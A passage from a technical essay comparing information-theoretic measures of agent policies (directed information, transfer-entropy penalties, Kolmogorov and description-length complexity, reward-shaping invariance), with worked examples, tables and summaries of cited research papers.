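Now suppose the light alternates between left and right, and the agent ignores it but also alternates, using an internal count. If the two are in step, the action always matches the state, and I(S;A) is 1 bit. After the first action, though, the agent's past actions predict all its later ones, so the directed information is at most 1 bit for the whole run, or 0.001 bits per step over 1,000 steps.

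In the last case, the agent presses left or right at random, and a screen, which is the state, then shows which button the agent pressed. Tsur and colleagues give an equivalent example, in which the mutual information between the two sequences is n − 1 bits but all of it runs from actions to states. *Finite State Channels With Time-Invariant Deterministic Feedback* (Permuter, Weissman and Goldsmith, 2009) describes the same problem in a communication channel. If a channel that outputs pure noise receives its own previous output as its next input, the mutual information between input and output approaches 1 bit per step, yet the channel cannot carry a message.

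The table gives long-run values in bits per step.

| Agent | Single-step I(S;A) | Directed information | Mutual information between whole sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the previous random cue | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternates by counting, in an alternating world | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Acts at random, in a world that records its actions | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Directed information also gives a sensible rate of 1 bit a second for the earlier agent that steers 100 times a second towards a signal that changes once a second. The first decision after each change contributes 1 bit and the other 99 contribute nothing, because the previous action predicts them.

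A low value still has more than one explanation. An agent that copied the alternating light would produce the same record as the agent that counts, so its directed information would also be close to zero. Someone would have to make the light break its pattern and see which agent still copied it to tell them apart.

### Penalising directed information

If an agent is penalised for directed information, it can save bits by making its actions predictable from one another. Tanaka, Sandberg and Skoglund (2017), in *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, studied agents that minimise

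total cost + (1/β) Σₜ I(Sₜ₋ₘ,…,Sₜ; Aₜ | Aₜ₋ₙ,…,Aₜ₋₁)

with information in nats. (They write β for the price of information, which is 1/β here.) The numbers m and n say how many past states and actions the measure covers. If both are unlimited, the sum is the directed information.

An ordinary Markov decision process has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Tanaka and colleagues prove that, with the penalty, the agent may also need its last n actions but never needs past states. Any policy that uses past states can be replaced by one that has the same average behaviour for each combination of current state and recent actions. The replacement has the same expected costs and can't increase the information.

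Their algorithm extends Blahut–Arimoto to many steps. It repeats two passes:

1. Going forward in time, use the current policy to work out how often each combination of state and recent actions occurs. From this, calculate the default, which is the probability of each action given the recent ones.
2. Going backward from the last step, work out the future cost of each action, including information penalties. Make the new policy proportional to the default times an exponential that falls as this cost rises.

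The computation required grows linearly with the number of steps but exponentially with n. With five possible actions, remembering one more past action multiplies the computation by five.

The guarantee is weaker than for a single decision. Any policy that the algorithm approaches satisfies a necessary condition for optimality, but it may not be globally or even locally optimal. Tanaka and colleagues show this with an example that has two states and two steps, where each mismatch between action and state adds a penalty of 1 and the first action sets the second state. If information also adds a penalty of 1 per nat, always taking the same action gives a total penalty of 0.5, because the agent makes the second state predictable and needs no information. But if the algorithm starts from a uniformly random policy, it keeps treating the two actions alike and settles at a total penalty of 0.76.

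They also prove that directed information is a lower limit on communication. If a remote sensor sends the controller a digital message at each step, the total length of the messages can't be less than the directed information from states to actions, even if the sensor and controller both remember everything.

Tanaka and colleagues simulated a traveller, Alice, who follows Bob's directions through a maze, to see how the penalty changes behaviour. Bob knows the maze but is penalised for using information about Alice's position. A short route runs past several dead ends, and a longer one is easier to follow. Alice moves as instructed about 80% of the time. Each step before the goal adds a penalty of 1, and missing the deadline adds 10,000.

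When Bob had 55 steps and a default that ignored earlier instructions, he chose the short route at a penalty of 1 per nat and the long route at 10 per nat. When the default could depend on the previous instruction, he chose the short route even at 10 per nat. This is probably because directions often repeat along a corridor, and a repeated instruction adds little penalty if it can be predicted from the last one. So whether an agent avoids a demanding route can depend on how the penalty accounts for its memory, even if the penalty per nat stays the same.

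### A penalty for new information

Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, condition on the agent's previous state as well as its previous action. The information used at the next step is I(Sₜ₊₁; Aₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ). This is narrower than Massey's quantity because it includes only what the agent couldn't have predicted from the last step. In a deterministic environment it is always zero, because the previous state and action determine the next state.

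A Bellman equation gives the value of a choice now in terms of the value of the choices that follow. Tiomkin and Tishby write one for information and combine it with the usual one for reward. If G(s,a) is the expected future information minus β times the expected future reward, then

G(s,a) = average of { log [π(a′|s′) / p(a′|s,a)] − β × reward + G(s′,a′) }

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and p(a′|s,a) is the prediction of the next action from the last step. The agent looks for the policy that makes G as small as possible.

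In a maze of 625 cells, the agent lost 1 point per step until it reached the goal. At β = 0.05 it went through a narrow door, and at β = 0.005 it took a longer route. Its use of information peaked at the entrance to the door. Tiomkin and Tishby suggest that designers should choose a processor that can handle such peaks, because the average would understate what the agent needs.

However, their solution sets p(a′|s,a) to a uniform distribution, which is not generally the best prediction of the next action. With a uniform prediction, the penalty is just the entropy bonus of maximum-entropy learning. The peak at the door may therefore show only that the agent's moves there had to be precise, whether or not it needed new information to choose them.

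### Robust predictable control

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, applied a similar idea to neural networks. Their agent has three parts. An encoder turns the current state sₜ into an internal code zₜ, a policy chooses an action from the code, and a model predicts the next code from the current code and action. At each step, the agent's reward falls by an amount proportional to

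log φ(zₜ|sₜ) − log m(zₜ|zₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁)

where φ is the encoder's probability for the code and m is the model's. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as paying for bits and getting a refund on those the agent had already predicted. If the encoder is certain of a code to which the model gave a probability of one quarter, the charge is 2 bits. If the model gave it 90%, the charge is 0.15 bits.

With the best possible model, the average penalty is I(Sₜ; Zₜ | Zₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁). This resembles a term of directed information, but it measures how much new information about the state enters the internal code rather than how much appears in the action.

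Training adjusts all three parts together. The encoder learns to leave out details that are hard to predict and don't help much with the task. The policy also learns to seek predictable situations, because its actions affect how well the model can predict the next code. In a driving simulation, agents under a tight limit overtook fewer cars. In another, where they had to stay in lane, they stayed farther behind the car in front. The agents used more bits when another car was within 15 metres, and staying more than 30 metres back avoided this.

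The refund greatly improves performance. With 0.3 bits per observation, the agent earned 3,562 points on a simulated walking robot task. An agent with a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, earned 1,978, and agents that compressed each observation separately earned about 530. The recurrent network could in theory have learned the same strategy, but Eysenbach and colleagues suspect it was harder to train.

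Because the agent can predict its own codes, it can keep acting when observations are missing. When Eysenbach and colleagues removed observations at random, all the methods did about equally well with few missing, but theirs earned more reward once a large share was gone. Compressed agents also coped better than an uncompressed one when a four-legged robot became heavier or the ground became more slippery.

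The theory behind this robustness is weaker than the experiments. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that an agent that acts on predictions alone earns at most R√(C/2) less than one that sees every state, where R is the largest possible return and C is the information the agent uses per episode, in nats. Once C reaches 2 nats, this bound equals R. An agent that uses 0.3 bits per observation reaches 2 nats in about ten observations, so the theorem can't explain the results over long episodes. Eysenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that their agents often earn less on the task they trained on, and that a penalty on information may discourage exploration.

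### Reading, storing and acting

An agent with memory reads information from the world, stores it, and uses it to choose actions. Suppose it sees one of four equally likely symbols, waits 99 steps, and then presses the matching key. It reads 2 bits at the start, stores them while it waits, and uses them at the end. The directed information is 2 bits, all from the final step. It would still be 2 bits if the agent had also read and stored the symbol's colour but never acted on it.

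The robust predictable control penalty mainly measures reading. The agent's encoder receives only the current state, so during normal operation it couldn't remember a symbol that had disappeared. Some information may also be easier to read than the rest. *Transfer Entropy in MDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Bharadwaj, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2018) considers a Mars rover with its own sensors that can also receive data from a scouting helicopter. The paper penalises only the information that flows from the helicopter's data to the rover's actions, beyond what the rover's sensors and earlier actions provide.

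Storage has a physical cost, which Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *The Work Capacity of Channels with Memory*, analyse using thermodynamics. Their agent repeatedly sends an action to its environment and receives an observation. In principle, it can extract energy by turning something predictable into something random, and must spend energy to do the reverse. If M is the agent's memory, the most energy it can gain per round, on average over a long run, is

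H(A|M) − H(S|M)

in units of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The agent does best if it can predict its observations but has no record of its own actions.

When actions don't affect the environment, an agent can be as efficient as possible and also predict its observations as well as possible. When they do, it may have to remember its actions to predict what it will see. Fiderer and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always produces the observation 0, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The most efficient agent takes the first action about 71% of the time, forgets which one it took, and gains 0.27 units per round, compared with 0.19 if it chose evenly and forgot. An agent that predicts as well as possible has to remember its action, so H(A|M), the uncertainty about the action given the memory, is zero and the agent can't gain anything.

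This does not mean that forgetting is generally good for an agent, because the calculation leaves out any reward for doing a task and the energy involved is far below what a computer uses. But it shows that memory of past actions can reduce measured information use while increasing energy use. In Tanaka and colleagues' maze, conditioning on the previous instruction reduced the measured information use, but they didn't count the memory Bob needed to remember that instruction. Fiderer and colleagues also distinguish this changing memory from the fixed memory that holds the agent's rule for acting. Neither directed information nor their energy calculation accounts for the size of that rule.

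### Language-model agents

A language model's context contains what it has written as well as what it has received. If the analyst treats the whole context as the state, I(S;A) includes any dependence of the model's actions on its own earlier text. Suppose a model picks one of four plans with equal probability on its first turn and writes it down, and on every later turn the four plans call for four different tools. The context then carries 2 bits of information about each later action, even if the model ignores every message and tool result it receives.

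A better approach is to separate the outside inputs, Xᵗ, from the model's own text and actions, Aᵗ⁻¹, and calculate Σₜ I(Xᵗ; Aₜ | Aᵗ⁻¹). This sum is zero for the agent with four plans. It stays zero if the agent saves its plan in a file and reads it back later, since the file only repeats the agent's own text. But if the analyst's record leaves out the reasoning in which the agent chose the plan, the file will look like outside information.

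Tsur and colleagues report proposals to use directed information to measure how context influences each token and how well a model uses long-range memory. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) builds an information theory of language models around directed information and defines a backward version, which measures what later inputs reveal about the current output.

If an agent's probabilities are readable, researchers can get P(aₜ|xᵗ,aᵗ⁻¹) directly from its model. P(aₜ|aᵗ⁻¹), the prediction from the agent's own text alone, is harder to get. Researchers could train a second model on only the agent's side of many transcripts. An imperfect second model would make the estimate of policy information too high on average, for the same reason that an imperfect default policy overstates policy complexity. Running the original model on transcripts with the outside inputs deleted would be quicker,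 but it may predict poorly from such unusual transcripts, and the estimate could then be far too high.

The same method works for a recurrent network that controls a robot. The network's action probabilities already take its memory into account, so only the prediction from earlier actions has to be learned. The exception is a network that makes random choices and stores them in its memory. Its action probabilities then depend on those choices as well as on the history, and the estimate counts the choices as information from the world.

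### Estimating directed information from records

When the analyst has only a record of states and actions, the simplest method is to count short sequences instead of single state-action pairs. The process must be stable over time, and the analyst must decide how many steps to look back. Tsur and colleagues report that, for suitable processes, the typical error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded steps, or faster if the true value is zero.

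However, the number of possible sequences grows quickly as the analyst looks back further. If four states and four actions are chosen independently at random, the true value is zero. With 100,000 steps, the estimate averages about 0.001 bits when the analyst looks back one step and 0.02 bits when the analyst looks back two. Each further step multiplies the error by about 16, until the data are too sparse for this approximation to hold.

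Looking back too few steps causes a different error. Even if a short history of states and actions is enough to predict what comes next, a short history of actions alone may not be. The estimate is then too high because it includes information about the next action that a longer history of actions would have provided without the states.

Neural networks can handle longer histories and continuous signals, but with fewer guarantees. *TENDE* (Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues, 2025) uses diffusion models to estimate transfer entropy and reports better accuracy than earlier neural methods on simulated and real data. *Embedded Polygon Symbolic Transfer Entropy (EPSTE)* (2026) finds that performance also differs greatly between representations of brain-imaging signals, even with the same network design and training procedure. Before using such a method on an agent, an analyst can test it on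 the three agents in the table, where the correct values are 1, 0 and 0 bits per step.

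## Does a policy that uses few bits have a short description?

Policy complexity does not include the size of the agent's stored rule, so a policy can use very little information per decision and still need a long description. A short description is also possible for a policy that uses a lot of information.

Some researchers have treated the number of bits a policy uses and the length of its description as the same thing. The 2020 study of the image task and *Ebb and Flow* argues that an agent has to describe its policy in some programming language, and that a longer program takes up more memory. It then uses I(S;A) to measure the program's length. *An information-theoretic account of semantic interference in word production* likewise says that I(S;A) reflects how many bits an agent must store to remember a policy, or must see to learn it. Testing these claims requires a definition of description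 length that doesn't depend on I(S;A).

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of 10,000 ones in a row, which a one-line loop can print. They extend the definition to functions, so it also applies to policies. The complexity of a deterministic policy is the length of the shortest program that takes any state and returns the action. For a stochastic policy, the program must return each probability π(a|s) to any requested precision.

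Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, because there aren't enough short programs. Fewer than 2ᵐ programs are shorter than m bits, and each prints at most one string. So programs shorter than 9,990 bits can print fewer than one in 1,000 of the 10,000-bit strings.

K(x) depends on the programming language, but switching languages adds at most the length of a compiler, however long the string is, because a program in one language can run in another if a compiler comes with it. This added length can matter for small policies, since someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for one particular table of 1,000 random actions. But no language can do this for more than a tiny fraction of such tables, because the number of short programs is limited in every language.

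No program can calculate K(x) for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity was at least a million bits. That string would have a description of little more than 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction. Researchers can show that a policy has a short description by writing a short program for it, but they generally can't prove that no shorter one exists. File compressors such as gzip give an upper limit on K(x), which can be far too high if the string has a pattern that the compressor isn't designed to detect, such as the digits of π.

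### Policies with the same information and different descriptions

Suppose the state is a row of ten bits, all 1,024 states are equally likely, and the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. One policy copies the first bit of the state. Another computes the parity of all ten bits, choosing 1 if the number of ones is odd. A third follows a table filled in at random, with each action appearing in exactly 512 states. All three policies are deterministic and use each action half the time, so each has a complexity of 1 bit.

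In Python, the line "a=s[0]" copies the first bit and "a=sum(s)%2" computes the parity. At 8 bits per character, these lines take 48 and 80 bits. There are about 2 to the power of 1,019 balanced tables, so picking one out takes about 1,019 bits. In any given language, fewer than one in 800 of these tables have a program shorter than 1,009 bits.

In another case, there are 2²⁰ states, or about a million, all equally likely. The agent takes action 0 in all but 1,000 of them, which are scattered at random. Its policy complexity is only 0.011 bits, because it nearly always does the same thing. Listing the exceptions takes 20 bits each, or 20,000 in total. The order of the list doesn't matter, which saves about 8,500 bits, but the description still takes about 11,500 bits.

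| Policy | Equally likely states | Policy complexity (bits per decision) | Description (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take action 0 | 1,024 | 0 | 24 |
| Copy the first bit | 1,024 | 1 | 48 |
| Compute the parity of all ten bits | 1,024 | 1 | 80 |
| Follow a random balanced table | 1,024 | 1 | About 1,019 |
| Take action 0, with 1,000 scattered exceptions | 1,048,576 | 0.011 | About 11,500 |
| Name the state (1,024 actions) | 1,024 | 10 | 24 |

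The lengths given in the table for the short descriptions are those of lines of Python, and shorter programs may exist. The policy that uses the most information per decision has one of the shortest descriptions, while the policy with the longest description uses almost none.

Even a policy that uses no information can need a long description. Suppose an agent ignores its surroundings and plays back a fixed list of 1,000 random left and right moves. Its directed information is zero, but storing the list takes about 1,000 bits.

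Mutual information does not reflect these differences because it depends only on probabilities. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that any one-to-one renaming leaves it unchanged, so swapping the labels of the states has no effect. Shuffling the 1,024 states at random would turn the first-bit rule into a random table but leave its mutual information at 1 bit.

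The counterexamples also affect the claim about learning. Someone who saw the right action in 512 of the states could work out the first-bit rule and apply it to the other 512. The same number of examples from the random table would reveal almost nothing about the other states. The 2020 study relies on the principle that a rule generalises well if its description is much shorter than the number of examples, but that principle is about description length, not I(S;A).

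### What the bits per decision pay for

Policy complexity measures the length of messages about actions, not the length of the policy's description. By Shannon's coding theorem, the best code for a random source with known probabilities uses, on average, between H and H + 1 bits per symbol, where H is the source's entropy. This average excludes the bits needed to describe the code itself, which the sender and receiver must agree on in advance.

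*Rate-Constrained Remote Contextual Bandits* (Pase, Gündüz and Zorzi, 2022) applies this kind of reasoning to policies. In a contextual bandit, an agent sees a situation, picks one of several options and receives a reward. In the paper's version, a decision-maker sees the situations of many agents at once but can't act, so it has to send a message to a controller, which picks an option for each agent. For example, an advertiser might know who is visiting a website, while another company's system places the ads on the page.

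As the number of agents grows, the shortest message that conveys the policy approaches I(S;A) bits per agent. Across the group, the controller only has to match how often the policy pairs each situation with each option, not the exact choices the decision-maker would have made. For a policy like that of the two-state agent that is right 90% of the time, sending every choice takes 1 bit per agent, but matching the frequencies takes only 0.53 bits per agent in a large enough group.

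The messages can be this short because the decision-maker already has the policy. It looks up each state in the random balanced table, which takes about 1,019 bits, and sends 1 bit per state. If the controller could also see the states, the decision-maker could send it the whole table once and nothing afterwards, which would take fewer bits in total after about 1,019 decisions.

In the practical scheme that Pase and colleagues propose, the decision-maker sorts situations into groups, each with its own policy, and tells the controller which group each agent's situation is in. They assume that the controller knows the groups' policies, but acknowledge that sending these takes extra bits, so they suggest sending new ones only when the decision-maker's own policy has changed considerably. Their simulations had 50 agents, 16 situations and 16 options. With two groups, the messages take 50 bits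 per round. But if each probability took 8 bits, sending the two policies would take 256 bits, more than the 200 needed to send all 50 choices uncompressed.

In one of their experiments, grouping also helped the agents learn. One option was best in eight of the 16 situations and another was best in the other eight. One version of the two-group scheme lost less reward during learning than an agent with no limit on communication, which learned a separate policy for each situation. Another version, which measured the distance between policies differently, never found the best policy. The results are averages over only five runs.

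### When the two measures agree

The two kinds of complexity do agree on average for objects drawn from a known distribution. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that if P is a distribution that a program can compute, then

0 ≤ average of K(x) − H(P) ≤ K(P) + a constant

where K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes P. The average shortest description is therefore close to the entropy if the distribution itself is simple.

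Suppose someone fills in a policy table for 1,024 states, choosing between two actions in each and picking action 1 with probability 10%. The table's entropy is 1,024 × 0.47, or about 480 bits, so its shortest description averages about that length. If the states are equally likely, the policy complexity is about 0.47 bits. If the probability is 50% instead, the description averages about 1,024 bits and the policy complexity is about 1 bit. For random tables like these, description length is roughly the number of states times the policy complexity.

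For any deterministic policy with N equally likely states, N × I(S;A) is also an approximate upper limit on description length, apart from a few bits to record how many times each action appears. If all 64 squares of Frozen Lake were equally common, a deterministic policy would need at most about 128 bits plus those counts. The limit is about 11,500 bits for the policy with 1,000 exceptions, and it is too high to be useful for an agent that sees camera images. The limit fails if some states are rare, because a policy can have a long list of instructions for them that hardly changes I(S;A).

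The claim about memory and learning is therefore true if it refers to tables with no pattern. In the word-production account, the claim rests on work by Rubin, Shamir and Tishby in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how much worse a learned rule can do on new data than on the data it was learned from. These bounds depend on the divergence between the learned policy and a default policy chosen in advance. If the default picks an action for each state separately, the divergences add up over the states, and the total is N × I(S;A) when the states are equally likely and the default matches the learned policy's action frequencies. A default that favoured simple rules, such as copying one bit, would give a very different total.

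Grünwald and Vitányi prove a similar result for mutual information. They measure the information one string gives about a second by how much access to the first shortens the shortest program that outputs the second. On average, this differs from the ordinary mutual information by at most about twice the complexity of the joint distribution. For states and actions, the joint distribution includes the policy, so for a single decision the difference can be as large as the policy's description length. Over many independent decisions, the total information grows while the policy's description stays the same length, so the difference per decision becomes negligible.

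### Computing time

A policy also takes time to work out and carry out, and policy complexity doesn't measure this either. The 2020 study separates computing time from policy complexity, using route planning as an example. Finding the shortest route between two distant cities may take a long search, even if the answer is to stay on one highway for most of the way. A route across Boston may be quick to find but have many turns, so the right action depends more on the driver's location.

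This example concerns the time needed to find a policy, but the time needed to carry one out can vary just as much. A chess program that searched every possible continuation to the end of the game could be short, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe to choose a move. A table of the same moves would answer almost at once but would be too large to store. Both would follow the same policy, so they would have the same policy complexity.

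Wu and Sims nevertheless tie reaction time to the information used in each state. They cite experiments by the psychologist William Hick in which people's average response time rose roughly in proportion to the information needed to choose a response. Their formula predicts the same reaction time for the first-bit rule, the parity rule and the random table, because each uses 1 bit in every state. But a person looking at a row of ten lights could surely tell much faster whether the first was on than whether an odd number were on.

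The word-production account links information to time differently. An agent could propose actions at random from its overall action frequencies and reject each one until it found one that suited the state. Lower mutual information then means fewer proposals. With any of the three rules, the agent would need two proposals on average. The number of proposals doesn't include the time it takes to check each one, which is longer for parity than for the first bit.

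### Penalising description length

Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so practical methods use a narrower way to describe policies and count the bits or parts in each description. The type of description can change which policy looks simpler. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) divides the state space into regions where the same action is best, and one of its measures counts the separate pieces. Suppose the 1,024 states are positions along a line, numbered in binary. The first-bit rule has two pieces, a random balanced table has about 513, and the parity rule has 683. This measure therefore rates the parity rule as more complex than a random table, even though the rule fits in ten characters of Python.

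A more general approach is the minimum description length principle, which is to choose the hypothesis H that minimizes the sum of L(H), the bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and L(D|H), the bits needed to describe the data given the hypothesis. *Minimum Description Length Control* (Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues, 2022) applies this principle to agents that face many tasks. The data are the best policies for the tasks, and the hypothesis is a default policy that describes what those policies have in common. Unlike the default in policy complexity, this default can depend on the state.

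For each new task, the method goes through three steps:

1. Train a control policy, which chooses the agent's actions, to earn reward without departing too far from the default.
2. Store the control policy's action probabilities for a set of states.
3. Refit the default to the stored policies from all tasks so far, with a penalty on its own description length.

Both policies are neural networks. The description length of the default policy is the divergence D(ν ‖ p), where ν is a distribution over its weights and p is a distribution fixed in advance that favours weights near zero. During training, the program adds noise to the default's weights. A weight that works despite a lot of noise takes few bits to describe, because it doesn't need a precise value. Training therefore tends to remove connections that don't improve the default's predictions.

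In one experiment, an agent learned to reach goals in a building with four rooms. The goals were in two of the rooms for the first 20,000 episodes and in the other two for the next 20,000. The default policy learned to ignore the goal's location and mostly headed for the nearest door. With this default, the agent adapted to the new goals faster than an agent whose default had no penalty on its description and had overfitted to the old goals. It also adapted faster than an agent with the same noise and penalty on its only policy, so noise alone doesn't explain the improvement. An agent whose designers had hidden the goal from the default also adapted quickly.

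Moskovitz and colleagues also trained simulated robots on a series of related tasks. Their method learned the hardest tasks faster after training on more of the others. In a version where the task changed each episode, the default policy for a walking robot ignored the task label and several measures of speed. Hiding the same inputs by hand gave some but not all of the benefit, so the penalty must also have simplified how the default policy used its remaining inputs. These results are averages over eight runs.

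The number of bits depends on the design of the network and on the distribution p, and the method doesn't count the bits needed to describe either. A network can copy the first bit of the state with a single connection, but it needs to combine all ten inputs to compute parity, so parity would probably have a much longer description under this method than in Python. The method also doesn't penalise the control policy's weights. During training, the penalty for departing from the default is an average over the states the control policy visits, so the policy can store thousands of exceptions for rarely visited states with almost no increase in the penalty.

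Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, use the same method to model people's habits. They note that their measure is closer to algorithmic complexity than to mutual information. They simulate the Stroop task, in which people see the name of a colour printed in the same colour or a different one. They are told either to read the word or to name the ink colour. People are slowest when they have to name the ink colour and the word doesn't match it.

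In the simulation, reading was the more frequent task, and the default policy learned to read the word regardless of the ink or the instruction. The control policy had to depart from this default most when naming ink that didn't match the word, and the model also responded most slowly in that case. A default that ignored the state couldn't account for this difference, because with two equally common answers, reading a word and naming a colour would both take about 1 bit. The simulation reproduces the general pattern of people's reaction times, but Moskovitz and colleagues didn't fit the model to individual responses.

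## Does a simple objective produce a low-information policy?

The best policy for a simple objective, meaning one whose reward function has a short description, can require many bits per decision in one world and none in another. An objective ranks outcomes, but a policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so the best policy also depends on how often each state comes up and what each action does there.

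### The same objective in different worlds

Suppose a screen shows one of 256 equally likely symbols, each with its own key, and the objective is to press the matching key. The objective takes one line to state, but an agent that always succeeds has a policy complexity of log₂ 256, or 8 bits per decision. If one symbol appears 99% of the time and the other 255 share the remaining 1% equally, the same policy has a complexity of 0.16 bits per decision.

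A complicated objective can also have an optimal policy that uses no information about the state. Suppose there are 1,000 states and four actions, and the agent's choices don't affect which state comes next. Action one always gives a reward of 1. Each of the other three gives a reward below 1, drawn at random once for each state. Writing down these 3,000 rewards to ten binary digits each takes 30,000 bits, but the best policy is to take action one every time, which has a complexity of zero.

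The 3,000 amounts are part of the objective, even though the best policy is always to take action one, because they determine what to do if action one stops working. The best policy would then be to take whichever remaining action gives the largest amount in each state. That policy is a random table with a complexity of about 1.58 bits. An agent whose only objective was to take action one would have no reason to prefer any of the other three.

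### Changing the reward but not the best policy

Many different reward functions have the same best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a way to make a reward more complicated without changing what the agent should do. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses it again when it leaves. Over an endless run, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This remainder is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The same is true of runs that end, if the final state has a potential of zero.

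The potentials can be arbitrary, though designers usually choose ones that rise towards the goal to help an agent learn. In Frozen Lake, giving a random ten-bit potential to every square except the goal and the holes, where runs end, adds ten bits per square to the description of the reward without changing the best policy. With a penalty on information, the best policy at each β also stays the same, because the reward-complexity frontier moves up or down as a whole.

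Ng and colleagues prove that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant, no other change preserves the best policies in every world. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result to the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a particular task. A researcher who wants to measure how simple an objective is should therefore look for the shortest reward function with the same effect, since the one the designer wrote may be much longer than necessary.

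Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the objective equally simple. This doesn't change the best policy if there is no penalty on information. If each bit carries a fixed penalty, it changes how many bits the best policy uses, because doubling the rewards is equivalent to doubling β. In the earlier matching task with two equally likely states, an agent with β = ln 9 is right 90% of the time and uses 0.53 bits. Doubling the rewards raises these figures to 98.8% and 0.90 bits, and halving them lowers the figures to 75% and 0.19 bits. In the version where one state comes up 80% of the time, halving the rewards takes the agent from 0.25 bits to zero.

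### What an optimal policy reveals about its world

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, study a different kind of policy information, namely how much an observer learns about an environment from its best policy. The observer at first knows only the environment's n states and m actions, and considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. Learning which policy is best then gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment.

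With 100 states and four actions, that is 200 bits. The figure is the same for any non-constant reward that depends only on the state, whether the reward is 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else or a list of 100 arbitrary numbers. It is also the same whether the agent maximises discounted reward or average reward. It holds for total reward over a fixed number of steps too, provided there is more than one step or the agent has some chance of starting in every state.

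The proof uses a symmetry between policies. Suppose two policies differ only in state 7, where one goes left and the other goes right. If we swap the effects of left and right in state 7 of any environment and change nothing else, the second policy moves through the states exactly as the first did before. Every other policy has a counterpart in the same way, so if the first policy was best in the old environment, the second is best in the new one. The swap matches environments one to one and preserves volume in the space of environments, so the two policies are best in equal shares of that space.

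A series of such swaps can turn any deterministic policy into any other, so each of the mⁿ policies is best in an equal share of the environments, measured by volume. Harwood and colleagues also prove that environments with a tie for best policy have zero volume. Learning the best policy therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/mⁿ of the original volume, which provides log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits of information.

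This quantity measures how the best policy varies across possible environments, whereas policy complexity measures how actions vary across states within one environment and can't exceed 2 bits with four actions. Suppose the best policy in an environment is to go left in all 100 states. Its complexity is zero, but learning that it is best rules out all but one part in 4¹⁰⁰ of the possible environments, which gives 200 bits of information about the environment.

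In such worlds, the symmetry also means that an observer who sees the policy but doesn't know the environment learns nothing about the reward, because every policy is equally likely to be best whatever the reward is. If all 100 states count equally, the best policy's complexity averages about 1.98 bits for simple and elaborate rewards alike, and a much lower value would be a coincidence.

Harwood and colleagues extend the theorem to any distribution over environments that is unchanged by swapping the effects of actions within individual states. Few realistic distributions meet this condition, because real worlds have more structure. Turning the steering wheel left turns a car left on practically every road, so a world where it turned the car right at a single junction would be much less likely than an ordinary one.

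Harwood and colleagues show that the best policy contains at most n log₂ m bits of information for any distribution. Shared structure can greatly reduce the amount. Suppose the 100 states are squares on a grid with a known layout, and the observer doesn't know which of four buttons moves the agent in which direction. The buttons have only 24 possible arrangements, so the observer can learn at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, from the policy.

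The objective now also affects how much the policy reveals. An agent that heads for an interior square needs all four buttons, so its policy reveals their whole arrangement. An agent that heads for a corner needs only two, and its policy reveals 3.6 bits if the agent has a fixed rule for choosing between equally good directions.

The theorem doesn't cover rewards for the actions themselves. An agent that earns reward only for pressing left has the same best policy in every environment, so its policy reveals nothing about the environment. Harwood and colleagues leave such rewards to future work, along with random policies, memory and suboptimal agents.

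### Policies that are harder to represent than rewards

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A reward need never be much longer than a policy, because any deterministic policy is optimal for the reward that is 1 when the agent takes that policy's action and 0 otherwise. Many tasks can be specified with a reward much shorter than the policy.

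The shortest reward that fits a policy may not be the agent's objective. A reward of zero everywhere fits every policy, because every policy then earns the same total reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and choosing among them requires a further assumption.

Several formal results show how much more complex a policy can be than the reward and the rules of the world. They measure complexity by the size of the network or circuit needed to represent each one, which is closer to program length than to I(S;A). *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) constructs a world whose state is a number between 0 and 1. Each step doubles the number and drops the whole-number part, which shifts its binary digits one place to the left. The agent has two actions,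 and the second also adds a tiny amount, 2⁻ᴴ, where H is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. The agent earns 1 whenever the first binary digit is 1 and loses a small amount whenever it uses the second action.

The best policy takes the second action whenever digit H + 1 is 0. This turns the digit into a 1, which earns a reward when it reaches the front. As the state runs from 0 to 1, the best action alternates, dividing the range into 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces. With a discount factor of 0.9, H is 10 and there are 2,048 pieces. The policy complexity is only 1 bit, because the digit is 0 half the time. The earlier rule that copies the first bit also has a complexity of 1 bit, but it divides the range into only two pieces.

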